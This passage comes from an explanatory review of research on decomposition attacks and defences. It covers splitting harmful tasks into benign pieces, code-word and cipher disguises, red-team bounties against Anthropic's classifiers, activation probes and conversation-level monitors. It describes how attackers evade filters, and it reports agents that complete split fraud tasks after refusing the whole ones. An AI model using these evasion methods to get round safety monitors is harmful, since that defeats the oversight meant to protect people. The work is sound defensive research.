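Qwen did little better than chance on the biology questions but could still split them usefully. Brown and colleagues then trained it on harmless examples only to split questions better, and also let it ask more of the smaller questions. Its score rose from 52.0% to 68.8% with o3's help, and from 45.3% to 50.6% with GPT-5's. The training brought no consistent gain when Qwen had to answer the smaller questions itself, so it had evidently become better at asking questions without learning the answers.

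But a multiple-choice question lists the possible answers, which gives the splitter a good idea of what to ask about. Someone planning a real project has no such list and may not know which steps are missing, so the result is weaker evidence about long, open-ended tasks.

The weak model also has to be able to use what it receives. Llama 2 13B gained only four points from the same strong model that gave Llama 2 70B about 40. *Divide, Consult, Conquer* (Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a study of "capability laundering", likewise found that how much a strong model's help raised a weaker model's results depended on how able the weaker model was.

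### A memory of suspicious messages

Brown and colleagues also used their questions to test defenses. For comparison, they split WMDP questions in the same way to produce harmless messages on similar subjects. They scored each detector by the probability that it would rate a random harmful message as more suspicious than a random harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

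Llama Guard 3, given one message at a time, scored 0.60 on split questions and 0.71 on jailbreaks. Training it on examples of the attacks it would be tested on raised the scores to 0.76 and 0.89, but split questions remained harder to detect.

The team next tested monitors that judge users instead of single messages. A simple monitor that read each user's latest messages did well when half of an attacker's messages belonged to the attack. It failed when the attacker sent so many harmless messages that the relevant ones were no longer among the latest. The team's own defense instead keeps up to 30 of each user's most suspicious messages, however old they are, and has a model judge them together. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the score rose from 0.71 for single messages to 0.86 for users. With the trained Llama Guard 3, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the extra context helped the more capable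 judge more.

These scores still mean many false alarms. At a recall of 90%, only 13% to 19% of the users the defense flagged were attackers. The paper lists the other 81% to 87% of flagged users as a "false positive rate", a term that usually means the share of honest users who are flagged. An operator would need to know that share, but nobody can calculate it from these figures without the mix of users in the test.

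The share of correct flags did hold up when attackers diluted their messages. With one attack message in 4,000, about 17% of the flagged users were attackers, whereas almost none of the messages that the single-message detector flagged belonged to an attack. Part of this difference arises because the first figure counts users and the second counts messages, and attack messages were extremely rare by design. An attacker can also open a new account to start again with an empty list.

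### Agents that carry out the pieces

DecompBench, the benchmark in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, comes closer to completed crimes than multiple-choice answers do. It tests agents that act in a simulated company with databases, shared files and a chat system. Its 253 tasks include fraud and tampering with records, and GPT-4o split each one into three to nine subtasks.

The three guard models rated 97.3%, 96.5% and 97.0% of the isolated subtasks benign. In a sample of 150 subtasks, human raters agreed with each guard on at least 94%. If the flags fell at random, about a sixth of tasks split into six parts would contain at least one flagged subtask. That would help a defender only if the guards flagged ordinary office work much less often.

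The researchers gave seven agents each task whole and then in pieces, clearing the conversation between subtasks. The results of each subtask stayed in the company's systems for the next one. Six of the agents refused between 88.3% and 96.4% of the whole tasks and completed at most 2.8%. When the tasks were split, these agents refused at least one subtask in only 5.5% to 16.6% of them and completed between 42.7% and 68.3%. The seventh, the small open model Qwen3-Coder-30B, refused only 23.8% of the whole tasks, and its success rate rose from 15.7% on whole tasks to 32.0% on split ones.

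Agent errors, rather than refusals, caused most of the remaining failures, accounting for between 67.9% and 97.2% of failed split tasks across the seven agents. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer split tasks than the smaller GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which the researchers attributed to overthinking after reading the transcripts. A model that makes fewer such errors would presumably complete more of the attacks unless its safeguards also improved.

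As a control, DecompBench used a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose tendency to refuse had been removed. This weak model refused none of the whole tasks but also completed none, so they were too hard for it. Measuring uplift would also require knowing how many of the easier subtasks it could do, but it attempted only the whole tasks. DecompBench therefore shows that splitting tasks gets around refusals, but it does not show how much an attacker needs the guarded model.

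The scores also depend on how the team made the tasks. It started from 101 hand-written templates designed to be divisible and used a capable model to divide them. A 68% success rate on these tasks doesn't mean that an attacker could split 68% of harmful projects.

### Training on permitted answers

Kaunismaa and colleagues, who trained open models on a guarded model's harmless answers, tested the results on eight forbidden chemistry tasks. They measured how much of the gap between an open model and an unrestricted strong model the training closed:

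gap recovered = (trained − weak) / (strong − weak)

where each term is a model's score. If the open model scores 2 before training and 4 after it, and the strong model scores 7, the training has recovered 40% of the gap.

Llama 3.3 70B recovered 38.8% after training on harmless answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model tested, recovered 24.7%. Training the open models on textbooks or their own answers helped slightly or made them worse, so the benefit came from the strong model's answers, not from the extra training itself. The researchers also controlled response length, because graders tend to reward longer responses.

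Stronger models provided better training material. Training the same Llama model on answers from Claude 4 Opus recovered 71.1% of the original gap, still measured against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In a separate comparison, training on forbidden answers recovered 50.9% of the gap, compared with 33.7% for permitted answers. Safeguards that withhold the forbidden answers therefore reduced the gain by about a third.

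Stricter filtering did not stop the attack. One system with classifiers refused 99.92% of the harmless chemistry questions in the first set the team tried. But training on its answers to another set of permitted questions still recovered 49.0% of the gap. An unguarded model's answers had recovered 47.2% in a comparable test, so the system gave essentially no protection against training on this second set.

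### Good text and real results

A recovery of 38.8% describes the quality of written instructions, not the share of tasks the trained model can do. Because a single mistake can make instructions useless, Kaunismaa and colleagues tested their graders by planting mistakes in good responses. A common method, which counts expected technical terms, penalized only 10.5% of these mistakes. The team's own method, in which a model compares a response with reference answers step by step, caught 50.9%.

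Human experts also compared 120 pairs of responses. The new method matched their judgments 88% of the time, the term-counting method 75%, and choosing the longer response 72%. The headline result, that Llama 3.3 70B recovered 38.8% of the gap, would have been 61.5% with term counting. The lower figure is more credible, but the grader that produced it still missed about half of the planted mistakes.

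DecompBench provides firmer evidence on this point. About three quarters of its checks are fixed rules that inspect the simulated company afterward, such as whether a record has changed. GPT-4o judged the rest, at least in part, and agreed with a human grader on 91% of a sample. These checks measure what an agent did, but only in a test environment where no employee would notice and intervene.

Good answers may help much less with physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week randomized trial with 153 novices in a laboratory. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading language models without safety classifiers. Four of the 77 people with the models completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them.

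So few people finished that the trial can't exclude a moderate benefit. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with the models also tended to get further through the intermediate steps. The trial did not involve fragmentation, and the models were from mid-2025. But it shows that high scores on written biology questions are poor evidence of how much a model helps a beginner with lab work. The same caution applies to the biology and chemistry scores above, though less to code or other work that a computer can carry out.

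### When open models catch up

The case for monitoring the strong model is weaker if attackers can download a model nearly as good. Brown and colleagues repeated their biology test with larger open models in place of Qwen2.5-7B, and the extra help improved their scores much less. Qwen2.5-72B scored 68% alone and 78% with GPT-5's help. Qwen3-235B scored 73% both alone and with GPT-5, although Gemini 2.5 raised it to 85%.

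The comparison is imperfect because the team had selected the questions for being too hard for much smaller models, a condition that no longer held for these larger ones. Qwen3 was also one of the models whose agreement determined the answer key, which may have inflated Qwen3-235B's score. Llama 3.1 405B still gained 37 points from GPT-5, but its score without GPT-5 was low partly because it refused some questions. An attacker who trained it to stop refusing might need GPT-5 much less.

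DecompBench strengthens the objection. One of the six agents that completed at least 42.7% of the split tasks was GLM-5.3, whose weights anyone can download. An attacker who runs such a model privately can avoid the service's monitors.

Open models still lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which tracks the gap, put the average lag at four months in May 2026 and the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months in October. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that two open models performed as well on its narrow cyber tasks as closed models released four and five months earlier. In its 2025 evaluations, the lag was six to ten months.

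For any fixed task, then, the strong model's help may become unnecessary within months of its release. But strong models also improve. Jones and colleagues found that success generally rose with the ability of both the strong model and the weak one, and Kaunismaa and colleagues found that each newer strong model in the families they tested was a better source of training material. Attackers may therefore keep benefiting from guarded models by moving on to harder tasks. Brown and colleagues argue, but did not test, that a service could help even an attacker with an equally good model, because the service may run faster or have better tools.

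## Red-team tests of filters against splitting and encoding in one exchange

In the experiments described so far, the pieces were combined outside the guarded model's conversation. An attacker can also put all the pieces into one request and have the guarded model join them, or ask for the answer in a disguised form. Much of the evidence on how well filters catch such attacks comes from Anthropic, which has paid outsiders to attack two generations of its Constitutional Classifiers system.

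### Separate filters for requests and answers

In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues described the first generation. They wrote a "constitution", a list of rules about permitted and restricted content, which allowed high-school chemistry but not help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model then generated example requests and answers for each rule. The team paraphrased and translated these examples, rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks, and trained two classifiers on the results. One checked the request, and the other checked only the answer, updating its score with every token (a word or part of a word) so it could stop the model mid-sentence.

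In the first test, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get a prototype to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly all questions in a field. None of the 113 reports contained all ten answers at even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for practical use.

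A later version used smaller classifiers and covered only chemical weapons. It cut the success rate of machine-generated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4% and increased computing costs by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post about the same work, the increase was not statistically significant.

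The company then opened a guarded model to the public for a week in February 2025. The 339 people who got past at least one of eight questions spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four got past all eight, one with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic listed ciphers, encodings and innocuous substitutes for sensitive words among the most successful strategies.

### What the two filters missed

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described two weaknesses found in further testing. In reconstruction, the model itself joins the fragments of a forbidden request. In output obfuscation, the model disguises its answer, for example with code words or metaphors, so that the answer looks harmless by itself. An attacker can use both at once.

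Suppose a family's assistant must not tell the children about a surprise party. A child asks it to call any party "the dentist" and then asks for the weekend's appointments. The assistant replies, "The dentist is on Saturday at four." A filter would need to check the child's request as well as the reply to detect the leak.

Sharma and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem. They trained the request classifier to block attempts to set up a code that could not be understood from the answer alone. But the request classifier was then the only protection against such codes, and an attacker could hide the instructions from it by scattering them in fragments.

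Disguises also make the model's answers worse. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2%. Under two attacks that split the request and disguised the answer, it scored 49% and 32.3%. The lower score is close to the 25% expected from guessing, so a novice who can't check the answers would gain little from them. Cunningham and colleagues were more concerned about the difference between the two attacks, because it suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

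### Reading the request together with the answer

The redesign replaced both filters with an exchange classifier. It first checks the request, then checks the answer alongside the request, one batch of tokens at a time, as the model writes. In the party example, it would have both the code word and the appointment. Reconstruction also becomes easier to detect, since the model often reassembles the fragments in its answer, and the result tends to resemble the ciphers that the classifier has learned to block. The team gave its existing request classifier, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, the answers as well, so it didn't need to train a new one.

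Some requests are ambiguous until the model has answered them. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI judges that read only the request. When the researchers added a sentence asking only for a general explanation, GPT-6 Astra let through 56% of the harmful requests it had previously blocked. Whether those were mistakes depends on what the assistant would have written next, which the researchers did not measure. An exchange classifier could check this because it reads the response along with the request.

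Red-teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in the team's version of the old system over 695,000 queries, and two in the exchange classifier over 226,000. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The rate per query fell by about half, but at the old rate red-teamers would have found only about four in 226,000 queries, so finding two could easily be luck. The exchange classifier also cost 50% more to run than the old system.

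### A cheap check before an expensive one

Most exchanges are plainly harmless, so the team used a classifier that needs less compute to screen every exchange and send anything suspicious to a stronger one. Many false alarms are acceptable at this first stage because each leads to a second check, not a refusal. In an intermediate version, the first classifier was about a third the size of the second and sent on roughly 10% of traffic. The first classifier accounted for about 77% of the system's compute, so further savings had to come mainly from that stage.

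The final version uses an activation probe there. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces probes back to a diagnostic technique for finding out what information one can read from these numbers. Researchers have since turned them into monitors. A linear probe computes a weighted sum:

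score = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *b*

where the *a*'s are activations, and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that harmful exchanges get high scores.

The probe reads activations that the guarded model already computes, so it adds almost no computation. For a medium-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer takes about 377,000 operations per token. Running even a small separate model as a classifier would take about 8 billion.

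A single alarming word can make the probe's score jump, so the system averages scores over neighboring tokens. Training gives the most weight to where the probe's score is highest. Many harmful exchanges begin harmlessly, and without this weighting, training would penalize the probe for correctly giving the opening a low score.

If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

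final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Both scores are logits, a scale on which zero means a 50% chance of harm. Suppose the probe gives an exchange a score of 2 (about 88%) and the classifier gives it −3 (about 5%). The final score is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, or about 44%. The system refuses if this is above the limit the operator has set.

Combining the scores helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the combination let through fewer attacks than either did alone. The probe alone let through about 1.4%, nearly matching the Haiku classifier, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. The team chose the weights for this comparison using the same exchanges it tested on, which favors the combination, but equal weights did almost as well.

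### The new system against the old

The table compares the four designs that Cunningham and colleagues tested.

| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Computing cost (old system = 100) | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer filters | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
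| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is that the final system needs less computing. Anthropic estimates that it would add about 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with the 23.7% reported for the 2025 version.

The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic describes an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05% of queries, but the 0.38% comes from the small sample in early 2025. Anthropic's later version of the old design refused only 0.073%, and the final system's rate is about a third lower than that. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two intermediate ones. Most of the 87% drop therefore reflects either improvements other than the new design or noise in the first measurement.

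The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a trial in which the system scored real traffic without acting on the scores. The probe sent about 5.5% of that traffic to the classifier, and the system would have refused about one in 110 of those exchanges. The refusal rate does not measure recall, because nobody knows how many attacks the traffic contained.

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, a little under half the time the public spent on the 2025 demo. They found one high-risk vulnerability, or 0.005 per thousand queries, compared with 0.019 for the old design. At the old rate, they would have found three or four on average, but there would still have been about a one-in-nine chance of finding one or none.

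The three newer designs all read the request and the answer together. In total, they had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate. This is better evidence for the exchange classifier, but Anthropic also changed the tests for the last two designs. It replaced half of the questions, gave participants practice questions with grading criteria, and paid more for universal jailbreaks.

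### What the bounties rewarded

Anthropic chose the questions, paid the participants and graded the results. Bounty hunters found no universal jailbreak in the version with two classifiers, but experts outside the bounty program did, with considerable effort and automated tools. The bounty hunters' failure to find a universal jailbreak in the final system is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

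Some failures had causes other than misclassification. In the 2025 prototype, a programming error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the answer classifier had flagged the text. The result at first looked like a universal jailbreak.

The focus on universal jailbreaks suits the threat of a novice who needs reliable answers to many questions. It suits fragmentation less well, because an attacker who lacks only one piece doesn't need a strategy that works on eight questions, and some attackers can collect the pieces from permitted answers without a jailbreak.

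Some participants in 2025 did something similar by rephrasing forbidden questions as harmless-looking ones. The answers contained enough of the expected details to earn points from the automated grader. Sharma and colleagues regarded this mainly as exploiting the grader, because they judged many of these answers much less useful than an unguarded model's. They acknowledged that the grader did not reliably distinguish general knowledge from information that would help an attacker.

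Independent tests can have a similar gap. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that scores models on whether they refuse harmful requests, including under common adversarial techniques, and whether they answer harmless ones. So far it covers only harms with no legitimate use, whereas fragmentation relies on requests that have legitimate uses.

An exchange classifier also has no access to other conversations. Even within one chat, detecting that permitted answers add up to a prohibited one over many turns is a different task. Researchers test it with benchmarks for conversation-level monitors.

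### Decoding before judging

Published logs of criminals' activity show little elaborate encoding, but ciphers worked well enough in Anthropic's demo to matter. Small filters can miss them almost completely. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested two open filters, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, on 100 harmful prompts in 19 disguises. Neither filter blocked more than two of the 100 prompts in any true cipher. Results for milder disguises varied widely. When one disguise changed only how the letters looked, Llama Guard 3 blocked 85 prompts and WildGuard blocked none. General leniency doesn't explain WildGuard's result, because it blocked 45 of 100 harmless prompts in plain text.

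A filter may fail because it can't read the disguised text, or because it reads the text and passes it anyway. More safety training could correct the second failure but not the first. Zhang and colleagues used probes on the filters' own activations to distinguish the two. With one mild disguise, about 7 or 8 of every 100 harmful prompts got through even though the probe could detect their content. The method gave no reliable answer for true ciphers. In an early analysis of one cipher, the probe had probably picked up superficial features of the text. It suggested that Llama Guard 3 had recognized the content of 77 prompts and blocked none of them, but the model underlying the filter couldn't decode that cipher at all.

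*DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) adds a step that recognizes three disguises and turns the text back into plain English before the filter, Llama Guard 3, classifies it. It also gives the filter extra training on attacks. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the filter blocked.

| Disguise | Llama Guard 3 alone | With decoding and extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Common computer encoding | 2.6% | 98.7% |
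| Simple letter cipher | 4.8% | 84.9% |
| Translation into Zulu | 32.7% | 76.3% |

Across ten types of attack, most of which did not involve encoding, decoding alone raised the detection rate from 57.7% to 76.2%. Extra training alone raised it to 92.3%, and both together raised it to 94.1%. The test favored the trained versions because it used the same ten types of attack as the training, built from the same underlying requests. The false positive rate rose from 0.13% to 1.12%, but every safe prompt in that test was in plain English, so the figure doesn't measure how often the system would block a harmless message in Zulu.

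A decoding step also works only on disguises that its designers have anticipated, as the 2023 argument by Glukhov and colleagues implies.

Another option is to apply stricter treatment only to messages that look encoded. *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks* (2026) tested a defense that caused models to refuse 20% to 79% of harmless requests when it was active for every message. When a small model first checked whether a message looked encoded, refusals of harmless requests returned to their usual level. The check had a false positive rate of at most 1%. But the defense could then help only with messages the check caught, and the check's recall was the main limit on the whole system.

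Large current models seem to read disguised text much better than small filters do. In tests by Li and colleagues, translating previously blocked requests into Chinese got only 8% to 14% of them past each of the six judges, which included GPT-6 Astra. But the five general-purpose models took 4 to 24 seconds per decision and flagged 9% to 17% of harmless requests. The sixth judge, a faster specialized system, flagged 27%. The harmless requests were designed to resemble harmful ones, so these rates would be lower on ordinary traffic.

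### Using what the guarded model understands

A probe that reads the guarded model's activations partly avoids the problem of unknown disguises. The attacker needs the model to understand the message, and if it does, its activations may reveal the content. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five ciphers and the open model Llama 3.1 8B. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection, the probe scored about 0.6 while the model couldn't read the ciphers. After the researchers trained the model to read them, the same probe, without being retrained, scored up to 0.989, close to its 0.999 on plain text.

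The probe's training data also matters. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) reports that probes trained only on plain text had limited success with unfamiliar ciphers, and that adding a single family of ciphers to the training data helped considerably. Some of He and colleagues' training data already contained disguised exchanges, which may be why their probe adapted so well.

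Anthropic argues that a model's internal activations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its output. The cipher experiment doesn't test that claim, because the attacks did not adapt to the probe. He and colleagues also found that false alarms remained a problem in long professional conversations full of technical terms.

### Filters for many languages

Most people who write in Zulu or Hindi aren't hiding anything, so an operator can't treat a foreign language as suspicious the way it might treat a cipher, and the filter has to judge text in that language accurately. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) explains that a filter can do well in English and much worse in other languages because its training never covered the line between harmful and harmless text in them. According to *SingGuard* (2026), filters more often fail by missing unsafe prompts than by flagging too many safe ones.

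Training in the relevant languages can close most of the gap. *IndicGuard* (2026) describes a filter trained in English and ten Indian languages. Its F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, was 0.891 for requests in English and averaged 0.879 in the other languages. These scores don't guarantee good results in languages with little training text, and *UbuntuGuard* (2026) warns that high scores in English don't carry over to low-resource African languages.

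An F1 score doesn't show how many harmless requests a filter blocks. In *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) reported recall and false positive rates separately for 11 existing filters in 13 language settings. On simple requests, Llama Guard 3 8B caught 34% of violations and flagged 3% of harmless requests, while gpt-oss-safeguard-20B caught 94% and flagged 27%. When the researchers phrased the requests as professional or bureaucratic inquiries, recall fell to 3% for Llama Guard and 72% for gpt-oss-safeguard. On these harder requests, the team's own filter, trained on similar data, caught 97% of violations but flagged 19% of harmless requests.

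Language explains only part of these differences. Zhao and colleagues took their rules from regional regulations and supplied the relevant rule with each request to gpt-oss-safeguard and their own larger filter. Llama Guard relied on its general safety categories and may have missed some violations because those categories define forbidden content differently.

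## Benchmarks: monitors that read the whole conversation

To catch an attack spread over many turns of a single conversation, a monitor needs to see more than the latest request and answer. Since 2025, several research groups have built monitors that read the whole conversation and tested them on sets of attack and harmless conversations. The monitors catch nearly all the attacks in some sets and miss most of them in others.

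### What the monitor reads and when it stops the conversation

Pramod and colleagues define a monitor by its view, its cadence and its scoring rule. The view is the part of the conversation the monitor reads. The cadence determines which messages prompt a judgment, and the scoring rule turns what the monitor has read into a suspicion score, from 1 to 10 in their benchmark. The monitor raises its first flag at the first message whose score reaches a threshold the operator sets. In a live service, the monitor would then end the conversation before the AI agent carried out its next action.

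Monitoring the whole conversation takes more compute than monitoring single messages. In a conversation of 30 equally long messages, a per-message monitor reads 30 messages. A monitor that rereads the whole conversation after every message reads 1 + 2 + … + 30 = 465, more than 15 times as many. An operator can reduce the compute by running the monitor only after the agent's messages or by using a smaller model.

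A monitor that reads the whole conversation can still miss attacks if it judges each turn separately. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a type of monitor that scores how much harm each turn adds and stops the conversation when the running total gets too high. In theory, this rule detects attacks as quickly as possible for a given rate of false alarms, provided that the total tends to rise during attacks and not otherwise. But each piece of a decomposition attack looks harmless, so the total barely rises. The monitor caught 12.11% of successful attacks and flagged 15.1% of clean conversations, which is worse than flagging at random. Half of the tests used a simple keyword scorer, so the combined figures may understate how well the monitor could do with a language model as the scorer.

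### DecomposedHarm and the sequential monitor

After each new request, the sequential monitor from *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (2025) uses a language model to read all the user's requests so far and estimate the probability that together they serve a harmful goal. The monitor halts the conversation when this probability crosses a threshold.

The same paper introduced the DecomposedHarm dataset. In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) count 4,641 tasks in it, drawn from three older datasets. The part on AI agents has 582 harmful tasks and 583 harmless ones. Each harmful task is a list of three to thirteen requests, and people checked how the goal had been split. A label marks the request at which the goal becomes achievable, usually the last one.

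The developers compared ten models as monitors. Pramod and colleagues report that small models that were given worked examples or reasoned step by step did better than large reasoning models, at a fraction of the cost.

Pramod and colleagues later ran the same prompts on their own transcripts, and their results only partly matched the earlier ones. With the open model Gemma 4 as the monitor, the plainest prompt reached 94.4% recall at a false positive rate of at most 10%. When the prompts included worked examples, the monitor gave the highest possible score to between 10% and 31% of harmless conversations, so no threshold could keep false positives within that limit. Step-by-step reasoning required 49 to 80 times as much output and made the monitor slightly more accurate, but it made another model, Qwen3.6, slightly less accurate.

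Pramod and colleagues also wrote their own version of the sequential monitor, which reads the agent's messages as well as the user's. It performed well even with a small model. On the scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.94 with a model of 2 billion parameters and 0.96 with one of 27 billion.

An attacker can try to distract the monitor by mixing unrelated requests in with the pieces, which made attacks harder to recognize in the 2025 paper's tests. When Pramod and colleagues gave each gap between two pieces a 50% chance of receiving one harmless request, recall fell by only 1 to 5 percentage points. But this is mild dilution compared with the one attack message in 4,000 that Brown and colleagues tried. Monitors can also become less reliable as transcripts lengthen. In *Paranoid Monitors*, standard monitors rated harmless transcripts of over 30,000 tokens as more suspicious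 than malicious ones. In *The Oversight Gap* (2026), two of seven monitors that were nearly perfect on short sessions did little better than chance on long ones.

DecomposedHarm gives a monitor full credit for any flag at or before the labeled request, even a flag on an opening message that contains no sign of the attack. Two later projects tried to measure timing more precisely.

### The answer that completes the harm

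In *One Turn Too Late*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) defined the right moment to intervene as the earliest answer that, combined with everything earlier in the conversation, would give a capable person enough information to achieve the harmful goal. Blocking sooner may frustrate an honest user, and blocking later is useless because the attacker already has the information.

In the salary example, that answer is the second average. If the assistant had replied only that the average would be a little lower without the colleague, the same two questions would not have revealed the salary. A monitor that reads only the questions can't distinguish these cases. The team's monitor, TurnGate, therefore reads each answer before the user receives it, as an exchange classifier does, but it also reads the whole conversation.

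The dataset used to train and test TurnGate is built from 400 harmful goals and 400 harmless ones in chemistry and cybersecurity. For each harmful goal, an automated attacker asked a series of questions, adapting to the answers and trying another route after a refusal. After each answer, an AI judge assessed whether the attacker now had enough information to achieve the goal, and the first answer that brought it to that point was labeled as the one to block. With 20 conversations for each goal, the dataset contains 8,000 attacks and 8,000 harmless conversations. The harmless ones use much of the same technical vocabulary, so a monitor can't succeed by flagging alarming words.

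TurnGate is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The team first trained it on the labeled answers, then improved it by rewarding well-timed blocks. The table compares it with other monitors on conversations about goals that were not in the training data.

| Monitor | Harmless conversations blocked | Attacks missed | Attacks blocked early | Attacks blocked at the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
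| Llama Guard 3 | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Sequential monitor with Qwen3-4B | 10.2% | 83.1% | 8.6% | 8.3% |
| Sequential monitor with GPT-5.2 | 35.2% | 41.2% | 29.6% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-4B trained on whole-conversation labels | 39.1% | 8.9% | 62.9% | 28.2% |
| TurnGate | 16.6% | 17.7% | 40.9% | 41.4% |

Compared with the sequential monitor using GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, TurnGate missed fewer than half as many attacks and blocked fewer than half as many harmless conversations. The labels on individual answers made a large difference, because without them the same small model learned to block too much and too soon. Even with the labels, TurnGate blocked one in six harmless conversations. Ordinary traffic would presumably trigger it less often, but these harmless conversations resemble those of honest chemists and security staff.

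Part of TurnGate's lead comes from training on the same kind of attack it faced in the test. When trained only on chemistry and tested on cybersecurity, it missed 50.3% of attacks, compared with 20.8% for a version trained on cybersecurity. When trained on cybersecurity and tested on chemistry, it blocked 26.1% of harmless conversations, compared with 2.6% for a version trained on chemistry.

A live attacker that could respond to blocks did much better than the recorded ones. It succeeded on 26% of goals after one round of five attempts and on just under 68% after five rounds. Against the next-best defense, it succeeded on about 77% after five rounds. These results fit the theory of Sun and colleagues, in which a defense that works well on the first attempt becomes less effective with retries.

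The labels are also limited because an AI judge decided when the attacker had enough information. The experiment did not measure whether anyone could use that information, so the results are weak evidence about uplift. In the paper's example attack, the last request openly states a criminal purpose. That conversation is closer to gradual escalation than to pure decomposition, and a good per-message monitor should have caught it.

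### A window for timely flags

The benchmark that Pramod and colleagues published from the University of Oxford in October 2026 concerns agents that act, not just chatbots that answer. Its roughly 6,200 transcripts fall into four groups:

- 1,165 conversations based on the agent tasks in DecomposedHarm, about half of them harmful
- 582 versions of the harmful conversations with harmless requests mixed in
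- 1,644 copies of harmful conversations that end with the agent refusing to continue
- 2,828 conversations that contain a prompt injection, a malicious instruction hidden in something the agent reads, such as an email

For the first two groups, DecomposedHarm supplied only the user's requests. Gemma 4 wrote the agent's messages and simulated its tool results, so no real action took place.

An agent can do damage well before it reaches the attacker's final goal, so the team labeled a harm window in each attack. The window opens when the agent first commits to an action that is harmful in itself and closes when the agent executes the final goal. A monitor's first flag counts as timely if it falls inside the window. The median window in the decomposition attacks is 10 messages long, but some are much longer, including one that covers 44 of the 72 messages in its transcript.

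Suppose an office agent is allowed to book rooms and send invitations but must not let anyone use the company's hall for a private party. An employee arranges one through requests that each look ordinary.

| Message | What happens | A first flag here is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The employee asks when the hall is free | Early |
| 2 | The agent lists the free evenings | Early |
| 3 | The employee asks for a birthday invitation with the venue left blank | Early |
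| 4 | The agent writes the invitation | Early |
| 5 | The employee asks for the hall on Thursday for a "training session" | Early |
| 6 | The agent announces that it will book the hall | Timely (the window opens) |
| 7 | The agent books the hall | Timely |
| 8 | The employee asks the agent to add Thursday's venue and send the invitation | Timely |
| 9 | The agent announces that it will send the invitation | Timely |
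| 10 | The agent sends the invitation | Timely (the window closes) |
| 11 | The agent confirms that the guests have been invited | Late |

The window opens at message 6 because by then the false booking is keeping colleagues out of the hall. A flag at message 2 would be too early, since anyone might ask when the hall is free. By message 11 it would be too late, because the guests already have their invitations.

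### How a score of 0.95 can coexist with poor timing

The usual metric for whole transcripts doesn't account for any of this. It takes the highest suspicion score a monitor gave any message in each transcript, then measures how often a random harmful transcript has a higher maximum than a random harmless one. Suppose a monitor gives message 3 of the party transcript a 9 and never gives a harmless transcript more than 6. It gets a perfect 1.0, even though it flagged the transcript before the agent had done anything wrong.

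Pramod and colleagues evaluated 17 monitor configurations: 14 language-model prompts and three setups of existing guard models. The table shows how four of the prompts performed on the decomposition attacks with Gemma 4 as the monitor.

| What the monitor judges | Whole-transcript score | Recall | Timely flags, best threshold | Timely flags, threshold set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message, read alone | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% | 33.4% |
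| The overall purpose of the conversation so far | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% | 3.8% |
| The agent's current action, in light of the conversation | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% | 21.4% |
| Suspicious quotes that the model first extracts from the conversation | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% | 37.8% |

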